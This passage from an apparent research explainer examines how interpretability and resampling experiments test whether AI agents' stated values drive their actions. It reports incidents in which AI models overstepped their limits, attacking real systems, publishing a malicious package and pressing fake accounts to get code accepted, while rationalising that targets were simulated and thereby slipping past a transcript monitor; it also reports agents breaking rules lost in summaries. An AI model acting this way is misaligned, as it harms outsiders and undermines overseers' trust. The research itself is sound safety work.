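A feature's attribution score doesn't show what activated the feature or how its effect reaches the output, which is often indirectly. In Gong and colleagues' model, one attention head in layer 25 adds almost nothing directly to the score of the tool-call marker, yet patching it raised calls on "discuss" prompts from 3.6% to 40.4%. A head in layer 33 makes a much larger direct contribution, but patching it produced no extra calls.

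Attribution graphs map these indirect routes. Anthropic researchers introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer language model. The method first replaces the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, with transcoders. A transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP does to its input, while an SAE learns to reconstruct activations (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Both use only a few features at a time.

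The researcher then runs a prompt and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens, and a backward pass computes each contribution. The graph has nodes for input tokens, active features and possible output tokens, and arrows for the direct effects between them. The researcher removes the weakest arrows to make the graph readable. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* builds such graphs and also lets users change a feature's value to check whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

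For the disk agent, the researcher would trace the difference in score between the token that begins a question and the one that begins a deletion command, which cancels anything that raises both scores equally. The graph might show a path from the words that identify the recordings as the user's, through a feature for ownership, to the question. If the ownership feature is active but has no strong path to the output, the agent probably carries the information without using it at this step. A strong path from the confirmation rule in the tool description would support a rival explanation, that the agent asks because of the rule.

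### What a graph leaves out

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps. One reason is that transcoders imitate MLPs imperfectly. The graph includes the difference between their outputs as error nodes, which have effects but no label or explanation. Suppose the question leads by 3 points, of which the ownership feature contributes 0.9, the confirmation rule 0.7 and error nodes 1.4, so almost half of the lead is unexplained. The error nodes could contain more of the same value or a different consideration, such as a representation of being tested.

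Freezing attention also hides what causes the attention pattern. The graph can show that information moved from a folder's name to the final position, but not why an attention head attended to that name. If regard for the user's files works by directing attention to the owner's name, the graph will include the name as a cause but omit the value.

There is evidence that tool calls depend on attention in this way. Three late attention heads in Gong and colleagues' model attend more to the template for tool calls on "write" prompts than on "discuss" prompts, although the template is the same in both. Adding the tool-call vector to a "discuss" prompt restored almost all of these heads' contribution to the call. A graph with frozen attention would show the template contributing to the call, but not the internal state that made the heads attend to it. This omission matters more in some cases than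 in others. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's measurements, which did not involve tool calls, whole-state patches kept 90% of their effect when attention was frozen.

A graph for a tool-call token may also contain many features that respond to formatting. One late feature in Gong and colleagues' model responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions. Setting it to its value from "write" prompts produced calls on 37% of "discuss" prompts, nearly as many as patching the whole MLP (41%). This feature helps the model begin a tool call, whatever the reason for it. A researcher who looks for values among the strongest causes near the output may find mostly features like this one.

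A small, readable graph also shouldn't inspire much confidence by itself. Gong and colleagues ranked the connections between components with integrated gradients and kept only the strongest. The top 1,000 connections recovered none of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, and the top 100,000 recovered 81%. With another method, 18 components seemed to reproduce the whole difference, but random sets of the same size reproduced 98% of it. Without that comparison, the 18 components would have looked like the mechanism behind the call.

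Attribution graphs have mostly covered much shorter texts than agents read. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traced code generation in a model with 2 billion parameters, kept at most 8,192 features per graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. Gong and colleagues tested their vector on customer-service conversations, some of which were more than 15,000 tokens long. Interpreting a graph also takes a lot of work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label and group the features. The results were useful, but they covered only one model and fairly simple tasks.

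### Tracing an action to earlier context

Most work on attribution for agents asks which earlier text led to an action, and answers by changing the text instead of using gradients. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, show the model a finished rollout one piece at a time, where a piece might be a user message, a thought or a tool result. After each piece, they record the probability the model gives to the action it eventually took. The score of piece i is

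gᵢ = log P(action | pieces 1 to i) − log P(action | pieces 1 to i − 1)

The method ranks sentences within the highest-scoring pieces by how far the probability falls when a sentence is deleted and how high it stays when that sentence is the only context.

In one case involving a stated value, a family finance assistant running on Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to be extremely frugal. The user ignored its advice, bought an expensive gaming laptop and reported that it had helped them earn $800. When the user later asked about a $1,000 chair, the assistant recommended buying it. The user's report about the laptop got the highest score of any piece, and the sentences about money scored highest within it.

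This is a plausible account of how the assistant came to act against its stated value, but it concerns only the text, so it doesn't show whether the assistant's representation of frugality weakened or stayed just as strong and was outweighed. The scores also depend on order. If two pieces of text would each be enough to produce the action, the earlier one gets nearly all the credit. The method was tested on only eight rollouts, and the correct answers were sentences that all five annotators considered likely causes. The top-ranked sentence matched these in 94% of cases, which shows agreement with human judgement more than causation. The researchers also tried a gradient method for ranking sentences, but it ran out of memory on the long cases.

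*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that different questions about the same action can lead to different chains of causes. For example, what caused the disk agent to ask at all may differ from what caused it to ask about that particular folder.

Tests on the internals of web agents have been less successful. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model that tried to use nonexistent page elements, such as a search box on a page without one, in 32.6% of its 2,071 actions. Their best intervention, which strengthened all the attention heads in one layer and weakened three MLPs, fixed 8.9% of these errors and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions. Adjusting the ten attention heads that ranked highest in their causal tests, along with three MLPs, fixed at most 4.5% of the errors.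 They conclude that the cause is spread over many components, which single-component attribution struggles to detect. A value that shapes an agent's plans might be spread out in the same way.

### Where the gradient stops

A gradient from a tool call can reach activations at earlier positions, because attention reads from them. It can therefore attribute the call to whatever the disk agent represented while writing its promise, if the model reads that state again when it chooses the call. But the calculation treats the text as fixed, so it misses any influence the state had on the call by producing the promise.

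Each choice of a token blocks the gradient. A tiny change in the activations almost always leaves the choice unchanged, and a larger one can switch it abruptly to another token, so there is no useful slope to follow backwards. Tool results also block the gradient, because the command runs in ordinary software outside the network. Suppose regard for the user's files leads the agent to first check who owns a folder, and the result leads it to ask. Attribution will trace the final call to the ownership record, but not to the value that made the agent look it up.

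A researcher who finds that the ownership record mattered can continue the search by hand, running a new attribution on the earlier command that requested it. Aghzal and colleagues warn that no two steps share a baseline, because the context changes at every step, and that a failure may begin at an earlier step than the one where it appears.

Even a complete chain of such links doesn't show that the value caused the final action, for the same reason that the boulder didn't save the hiker. To test whether it did, the researcher has to suppress the value-related feature at the early step, let the model write new text and the tools return new results, and count how often the agent still asks. Some methods for finding faulty steps already replay rollouts. *ReCast* (2026) describes one, AgenTracer, which makes changes to the replays and inserts deliberate faults, then trains a model on the results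 to identify the step responsible.

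## Testing whether the reasons an agent writes down drive its actions

Gradients stop at every written token, but the words an agent writes can still influence its later actions, even after the internal state that produced them has faded. Researchers can test this influence without the model's activations, but they need its full written reasoning and a way to make it continue from text they have altered.

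### Editing, prefilling and resampling

A researcher cuts a rollout somewhere before the tool call and makes several versions of the text up to that point. One stays as it was. In the others, the researcher deletes a sentence of the reasoning, replaces it, or writes a prefill, the opening words of the model's next piece of reasoning. The researcher then resamples, which means letting the model continue many times from each version and counting how often it takes the action. The effect of a sentence s is

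effect of s = P(action | text with s) − P(action | text without s)

Suppose the disk agent asks in 90 of 100 continuations when its reasoning includes a sentence stating that the recordings belong to the user, and in 60 of 100 when it doesn't. The sentence then raises the rate of asking by 30 percentage points, give or take 11. Since the agent still asks 60% of the time without it, much of its restraint must come from something else, such as earlier text or an internal state that doesn't depend on the sentence.

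Deleting or inserting sentences in an agent's reasoning can give misleading results. A deleted sentence can look less important than it is, because the agent may write the same thought again a few lines later. The researcher can prevent this by forcing the agent to act at once, but that also cuts off any reasoning that would have changed the outcome. An inserted sentence can look too important, because the model might never have written it or because it tells the model what to do. For example, "I should ask before deleting" is closer to an order than to a reason. An inserted sentence that expresses a value should therefore not mention the action, as in the patching experiment on the disk agent. Inserting an irrelevant sentence of the same length shows how much any interruption would change the agent's behavior.

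Even a large effect doesn't show why the agent wrote the sentence. A promise to ask could make the agent ask even if it wrote the promise to please a grader.

### Choices made before the first word

If an agent has settled on its action before it starts to reason, the reasons it writes may only justify the choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for this in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether to call a tool. They trained probes on the activations just before the first word of reasoning. On two benchmarks, the probes distinguished runs that would end in a tool call from runs that would not, with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four pairings of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three of them. The early predictions agreed with those from the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

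As with Yap's probes, this may reflect only the kind of prompt the model had received, since one of the benchmarks mixes straightforward requests with requests that no available tool fits. To test for a causal role, the researchers averaged the early activations for each kind of run and steered the model with the difference between the averages. At the highest strength, steering changed the choice in 11% to 79% of runs with reasoning, depending on the model, the benchmark and the steering direction. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task did not change the choice in any run.

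When steering changed the choice, the written reasoning often supported the new choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it could not play music. With steering, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

Here, the steering vector influences the model's written reasons, which never mention it. It is less clear that the decision comes before the reasoning, because the researchers kept adding the vector while the model reasoned and acted. The vector could have affected the choice at any point, including through the written reasoning. The strongest steering changed 26% to 62% of Qwen's choices when the model reasoned first and only 18% to 29% when it didn't, which we would not expect if the reasoning had no effect on the choice. A researcher could separate the vector's direct effect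 on the choice from its effect through the reasoning by copying the steered reasoning into a run without steering and checking whether the choice still changes.

### One sentence in a maze

Editing gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning had large effects in the same grid world where the model barely responded to targeted edits of its activations. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the researchers stopped the model at 240 points in its reasoning, forced it to choose a move, and recorded the probability of each of the four directions. They then added a sentence saying that the second most likely move was correct, and forced the choice again. The table covers the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the one the model eventually made.

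| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Choices that switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Longer passages had a similar influence. When the researchers paired the description of one situation with the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had made in the situation described.

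The inserted sentence specifies a move, so the model may just be following a suggestion in its own reasoning. The researchers could have tested a reason by inserting a claim about the maze, such as the position of a wall, and leaving the model to work out the move.

In 753 decisions, the model wrote down which move it had settled on. In nearly all of them, the forced choice had already stopped changing, typically 523 tokens before the announcement. Deleting the announcement would therefore probably have little effect on the move. The reasoning before it may have mattered a great deal, because in the first tenth of its reasoning the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four moves.

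This may be why the two studies seem to disagree. A request to play a song with a volume control largely determines the right choice before the model writes anything, whereas the model has to work out a route through a maze. An agent's written reasoning probably has more influence when its situation does less to determine the right choice.

### An agent that explained away the evidence

The most detailed use of these tests on an agent's real conduct concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September 2026. In each case, the company was testing a model's hacking skills with a capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to find hidden data on an invented target. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had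 left it connected. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a login, which the model used to enter a real company's database. Early in the run, the model had noticed that the library's website resembled the real internet. It wrote that an upload to the real library would be an attack on the outside world and not okay. It then concluded, with fair confidence, that the internet was simulated, and carried on.

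The model had therefore stated a value, that harming real outsiders is unacceptable, and a belief, that there were no real outsiders to harm. If both are taken at face value, the model acted consistently with its value and was only mistaken about the facts. This was roughly Anthropic's first interpretation, published in July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* named motivated reasoning as a likely failure, alongside a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real.

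For the September assessment, Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise those signs. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run separately, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the results as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not say whether they were real or simulated.

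Some of this gap could be reasonable, because the model had read in its prompt that it had no internet access, which is a reason to doubt that a website is real, and the copies judged each result without that context. The model's answers to questions are harder to defend. The researchers interrupted the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. By action 250 of 1,881, only about 15% did, even though there was more evidence by then that the internet was real.

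The answers also depended on things unrelated to whether the internet was real. When the question included a promise that the operators would not read the reply, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the probability that the target was real from 5% to 2% or less, without any new evidence.

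### Statements that changed and actions that did not

Anthropic then tested whether the written belief controlled the model's actions. The researchers returned to two early points in the run, one where the model was exploring the network and one where it was about to commit to its plan. They edited the text at each point to make the internet look more real or more fake, for example with details of a real or fake security certificate, and resampled five turns.

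At the second point, signs of a real internet raised how often the model wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of continuations to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant for the exercise, stayed near 45%. At the first point, that share ranged from about 74% to 89%, and the edits again made no significant difference. In one continuation, the model wrote that it was looking at the real library or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

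If the model accepted the plan because it believed the internet was simulated, undermining that belief should have made it act less often. However, an agent can truthfully write that a target might be real while giving that only a 5% chance. At the end of these continuations, the researchers also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. After signs of a real internet, 17% of the answers acknowledged that they might, compared with 10% without any edit, and the error bars overlapped. The edits may have changed which possibilities the model mentioned much more than they changed what it would affirm.

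An unambiguous statement did change the model's actions. When the researchers added a line to the tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulated service, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do it. This suggests that the model does have some aversion to harming outsiders, which takes effect when the text makes clear that they are real. But the model may also have taken the line as a hint that the route was off limits, and Anthropic doesn't report a control for that.

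### How quickly a reminder fades

In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The researchers placed it at different distances from points where the model had taken harmful actions.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
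| No reminder | 0% |

After three turns of the model's own activity, the reminder had lost more than half of its effect, although its full text was still in the context. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action largely because it has already been following it, a kind of momentum. The researchers saw the same pattern in the two other incidents they analysed in depth.

Where a researcher inserts a value into an agent's reasoning can affect the result of the experiment. If the researcher places the disk agent's promise directly before the tool call, it may stop most deletions. The same promise may stop far fewer where the agent wrote it, early in the rollout, before it had listed the folders and started clearing space. An experiment on the agent's stated values needs to leave them in their original place, or at least report their distance from the tool call.

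### A model whose words did control its actions

An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, produced a different result. After its target shut down partway through the exercise, the model tested whether the internet around it was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It later recognised the company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

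When Anthropic resampled from the point where the model corrected a false belief, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, even though the original run looks like a value taking effect right after that correction. The researchers then edited the context or gave the model a prefill.

| Change | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details made to look fake | 0% |
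| Prefill asserting that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Neutral prefill | 14% |
| Prefill asserting that the situation is real | 100% |

Here the words clearly drove the action. The neutral prefill also seems to have had some effect, but it can't explain a rise to 100%.

The research model and Mythos 5 behaved differently partly because the experiments differed. Mythos 5 had to draw its own conclusion from the certificates, while the prefill put the conclusion that the target was real directly into the research model's reasoning. When the researchers told Mythos 5 that the host was live, which is close to stating that conclusion, it also abandoned its original route. In both models, then, a firm statement that the target was real strongly affected the action, but the models often didn't make such a statement when given only evidence. When the researchers replayed the period in which the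 research model tested its surroundings, it decided in 75% of cases that they were a simulation.

The research model seems to have had some reluctance to attack real systems. In one version of the experiment, the instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In another, the researchers asked whether it would take its next step if it knew the target was real. It indicated that it would not in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing its plan.

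We can't infer from the 5.5% figure how long the attack would have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further set of ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if whatever kept it going in one set also kept it going in the next, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the third incident, did not need to believe it was in a simulation to act against its target. It wrote that the target was a real company with nearly the same name as the invented one, and assumed that the exercise included it. Adding a record showing that the company was a long-established business hardly changed how often the model acted against it (69% before, 67% after). A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, mostly harmless reading of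 pages or data, and a note from the user prohibiting access reduced it to zero. The model's actions depended on what it believed about permission, so researchers who had edited only its beliefs about what was real might have concluded that its values had no influence on its actions.

### Signs of unwritten doubt

Anthropic also looked for evidence that Mythos 5 represented the internet as real while writing that it was simulated. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation, NLA descriptions suggested a real environment. The researchers also used the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, uncertainty words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

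Anthropic considers these readings inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence of a mismatch. For example, an NLA description of a web page as "real" might mean only that the page had loaded properly. In 4% of the model's reassuring answers to questions (103 of 2,430), NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation. But the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the descriptions may have paraphrased the text. Like other readings, these can't show whether an unwritten doubt affected what the model did.

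The resampling experiments and the questions are stronger evidence. The assessment as a whole led Anthropic to withdraw its July interpretation. The company wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

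The model's written claim that it was in a simulation also led an automated monitor to treat its actions as harmless, whether or not the claim drove those actions. Anthropic ran the incident through a system that uses another Claude model to review transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning.

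The company could not trace the bias to a single cause. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may have learned to assume that it is in one when it is unsure. In a comparison of two versions of Mythos 5, the one with more training on tasks that reward accepting a legitimate obstacle averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released version.

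### The British incident

Mythos 5 had behaved similarly in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had deliberately given the models internet access. In its first report on the incident, UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted such actions in nine of that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and used fake accounts to press for its acceptance. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In its reasoning, the model described its targets as "personas".

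Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this belief in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by editing the summary of earlier work that the model continues from when a rollout becomes too long to read at once. They stopped the run just before the model submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the tool results, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

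After about four additions, the model more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK," it continued in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, where one explicit line completely stopped the model from taking its original route. Timing may explain some of the difference. That line appeared in the latest tool output, and the researchers followed the model for only a few turns. Järviniemi's team put the information in a summary and gave the model 50 turns to drift back to its plan. Mythos 5's response to a scope reminder faded within three turns.

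Five other recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three of the six models, including Mythos 5.

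A direct question also brings up something the model may not consider while it works. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the remaining runs, researchers had no written concern to edit. A model's answer can therefore show that it is able to apply a value to its situation, but not that it does so when it acts.

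Järviniemi and colleagues also compared the reasons that models gave for holding back. In 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly cited scope or harm. Rerunning the scenarios without the obstacles could test whether these reasons drive the models' restraint. If they do, Mythos 5 should attempt many more attacks, and the other two hardly any more.

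A weakness of all the replays is that a simulator produced the tool results, so a model that wrote that its surroundings were simulated was now correct. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays of the incident because it showed too much awareness of the simulation. They think the main findings hold for the other models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, is to review both sets of incidents independently, but it had not published its findings when Järviniemi and colleagues published theirs.

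### A value without its trigger

A rule against harming real outsiders can affect an action only if the agent represents someone as a real outsider. Mythos 5 may have stated the rule as sincerely as a model can, and it may have an internal representation that would stop it from attacking a target it recognised as real. But for most of the run, removing that representation would have changed almost nothing, because the model kept interpreting the evidence in ways that didn't identify anyone as a real outsider. By the earlier definition, the value was therefore not a cause of the model's actions in those situations, though it might be in others.

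In simulated versions of the exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. In those runs, it never wrote that both the infrastructure and the people were real. The value may have prevented harmful actions unless the model judged that nobody real would suffer. Or the model may have settled on the action first and then produced whatever belief made it acceptable. Both explanations predict that harmful actions and convenient beliefs will occur together, but only the second predicts that the belief will change with whether the model needs it to justify the action, even when the evidence stays the same.

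A researcher could test the disk agent for this by giving it a prompt that tells it to respect what belongs to the user, and a folder with mixed signs of who owns the recordings. The researcher would run the task with plenty of free space and with the disk nearly full, and record what the agent writes about ownership and what it does. If the agent calls the recordings leftovers far more often when it needs the space, its belief about who owns them is changing to suit the task.

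A rise in deletions on the full disk would not be enough to show this, because the agent might recognise the user's claim and override it. The researcher can distinguish the two explanations by using a prefill that says the recordings belong to the user. The figures below are invented.

| Agent and disk | Unasked deletions, no prefill | With the prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent, plenty of space | 10% | 4% |
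| Agent that bends its belief, disk nearly full | 70% | 6% |
| Agent that overrides the value, disk nearly full | 70% | 65% |

For the agent that distorts its belief about who owns the files, a developer could have a separate model with no task to finish decide who owns them. This would do little for the agent that overrides the value, because its belief about whose recordings it is deleting is already correct.

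## Long agent runs: what changes and what it costs

Most experiments so far test one decision or the few turns around it. An agent that tidies a company's storage may work for hours, run thousands of commands and read a million tokens, and it may delete something because of a plan it made much earlier. The same tests apply to long runs, but they cost far more and their results are harder to interpret.

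### No single decisive step

In the incident with the malicious package, Claude Mythos 5 settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69 and published the package around action 1,400. According to Anthropic, it spent most of the session trying to upload the package, including looking for email addresses and phone numbers to register with. Strengthening the model's aversion to harming outsiders just before it published might have had no effect, even if the same intervention at action 67 would have led to a different plan. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for tracing behaviour to earlier parts of a run, notes that some behaviours have one main cause and others result from a chain of steps.

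Activation patching also needs two runs that differ in one respect, and agent runs don't stay comparable for long. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, where their web agent sometimes tried to use nonexistent page elements. They had 300 episodes on live websites, each with at most ten actions. To get matched pairs, they took steps where the agent had picked a real element and removed that element from its options, hoping it would invent one. It did so in only 38% of cases, and after a single step the two runs had diverged too far to compare.

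Information also accumulates in several places. When the researchers corrupted the list of options with random noise, the agent often made the same choice anyway. In half of the valid steps, it had already used the same element earlier, so it could recover the name from its own history. An agent can likewise repeat a value during a long run. The disk agent's promise may appear in its reasoning, a notes file and a comment in its clean-up script, so removing any one copy might change nothing.

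### What survives a summary

A model's context window limits how much text it can read at once. When a run approaches that limit, the harness usually prompts the model to summarise its work, discards the earlier text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. After that, an earlier representation, like concern for the user's files, can affect the agent's actions only through the summary, any recent messages the harness keeps, and changes the agent has made outside the model, such as files it has written. The model may, however, form the same representation again from the remaining text.

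Summaries often leave out the kind of sentence that expresses a value. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no code derived from the original. Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51, so part of the increase may reflect which models went through the most compactions.

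The researchers also examined 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the constraints on what to build, but 35.9% of those on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. "Never delete a user's files without asking" is the kind of constraint that summaries lose most often. An agent's owner may not notice the loss, because the agent can reread its files and carry on with the task. For the two models with the largest context windows, more frequent compaction barely changed the task scores.

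An agent can break a rule when that rule is missing from its context. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them for something the rule forbade. No model broke the rule while it was in the text. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes. To check that the missing rule was the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule in 60% of cases. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, there were no violations. GLM-5.1 also never broke the rule with an uncompressed context of about 5,900 tokens, so the length of the text did not cause the violations.

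The violation rate depends on which model writes the summary as well as which model acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, though each condition had only 15 runs. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules but by only 6 for actions models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. We would expect this difference if training had built the second kind of restraint into the weights, which compaction doesn't change.

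Salle and colleagues report that the agents that cheated in their runs began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also have less reason to restate it, so the cheating could cause the omission.

A researcher who suppresses the disk agent's regard for the user's files at step 50 and counts deletions at step 500 therefore needs to save every summary in between. Suppression might make the agent leave the promise out of its summary. That would be a real effect of the value, but it would occur through the loss of a single sentence. Putting the sentence back and resampling would show how much of the effect depends on it.

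Compaction can also change a model's answers about its situation. When Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript to ask about real-world harm, the share of answers that acknowledged it fell to almost zero after the first compaction, near action 870. The share jumped to about 40% after the second compaction, near action 1,690, and then settled around 30%. A test just before the second compaction would have given a very different result from one just after it.

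### Restoring the agent's surroundings

To resample a rollout from the middle, a researcher must restore the computer's state at that point as well as the text. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that common harnesses can undo changes to files but leave running programs as they are, so the two no longer match. In its comparison, a file-system snapshot takes 10 to 100 milliseconds but leaves out running programs. A snapshot of one popular type of virtual machine takes 0.2 to 2 seconds and captures the programs but not the files.

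*SPROUT* (2026) avoids the mismatch by forbidding background programs. Every command finishes before the turn ends, so everything that persists is on disk, and the system can save a checkpoint after each turn. This rules out tasks that require the agent to keep a server running. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saves running programs too, including a browser's memory, and can start many branches from one checkpoint. It does not guarantee that those branches will run identically when outside services or badly timed events are involved. *Planarian* (2026) also restores the state of remote services that an agent has changed, even if they have no checkpoint function of their own.

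None of these systems can unsend an email or remove a package that strangers have installed on their computers. The outside world also changes. As Aghzal and colleagues note, an agent can perform exactly the same computation before and after a website changes and get different outcomes, and a method that examines only the model's internals can't explain the difference.

Researchers therefore often have another model invent the tool results. Anthropic did this in its multi-turn replays, and warns that the invented results can't perfectly reproduce the original environment and may lead to unrepresentative behaviour. The risk grows with the length of the replay. If each invented result has a 1% chance of revealing the simulation, the chance that at least one does is 39% after 50 turns and 87% after 200. One remedy is to play back the recorded results while the agent issues the same commands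 as in the original run, and to invent results only after that.

### Storing and patching a million tokens

Suppose a model has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, each of which takes up two bytes. Saving the residual stream after every layer takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 MB for each token. A run of a million tokens takes 1.3 TB, and a hundred such runs take 131 TB. Researchers can save much less, but they have to decide in advance what they might want to know.

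| What the researcher saves from a million-token run | Storage |
|---|---|
| All layers, every token | 1.3 TB |
| One layer, every token | 16 GB |
| All layers, only the last token before each of 2,000 tool calls | 2.6 GB |
| The 64 active SAE features at one layer, every token | 256 MB |
| One probe score, every token | 2 MB |

Someone who saves only a deception probe's scores cannot use them later to look for evaluation awareness. They would have to run the model over the text again, which is possible only if they still have the same version.

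Patching is a bigger problem than storage. Patching each of 80 layers at each of 1,000,000 tokens, one at a time, takes 80 million passes. At one second each, that would be two and a half years of computing, and a pass over a long text can take much longer. Patching only every tenth layer, at the last token before each of 2,000 tool calls, takes 16,000 passes. But this can miss a value's effect, because the value may act at other tokens, such as where the agent read the folder listing.

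These passes measure only how a patch changes the probability of the action the agent took next. To find out what the agent would go on to do, the researcher has to run many continuations.

### How many resamples a rare action needs

An agent that deletes files without asking in 10% of runs may do so in 5% when a researcher strengthens some representation. To find out whether a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ is real, the researcher needs roughly

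n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

resamples in each condition. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 10% against 5%, n is about 430. For 1% against 0.5%, it is about 4,700, because an action that is ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as many runs to observe equally often.

With full-length runs, this soon becomes impractical. One benchmark in Salle and colleagues' study gives an agent up to ten hours on one high-end processor. At that length, 430 runs in each of two conditions could take 8,600 hours, almost a year on a single machine, and 4,700 in each could take almost eleven years. The most harmful actions are usually the rarest, so this kind of test is least practical for them.

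### Why a thousand samples can be worth five

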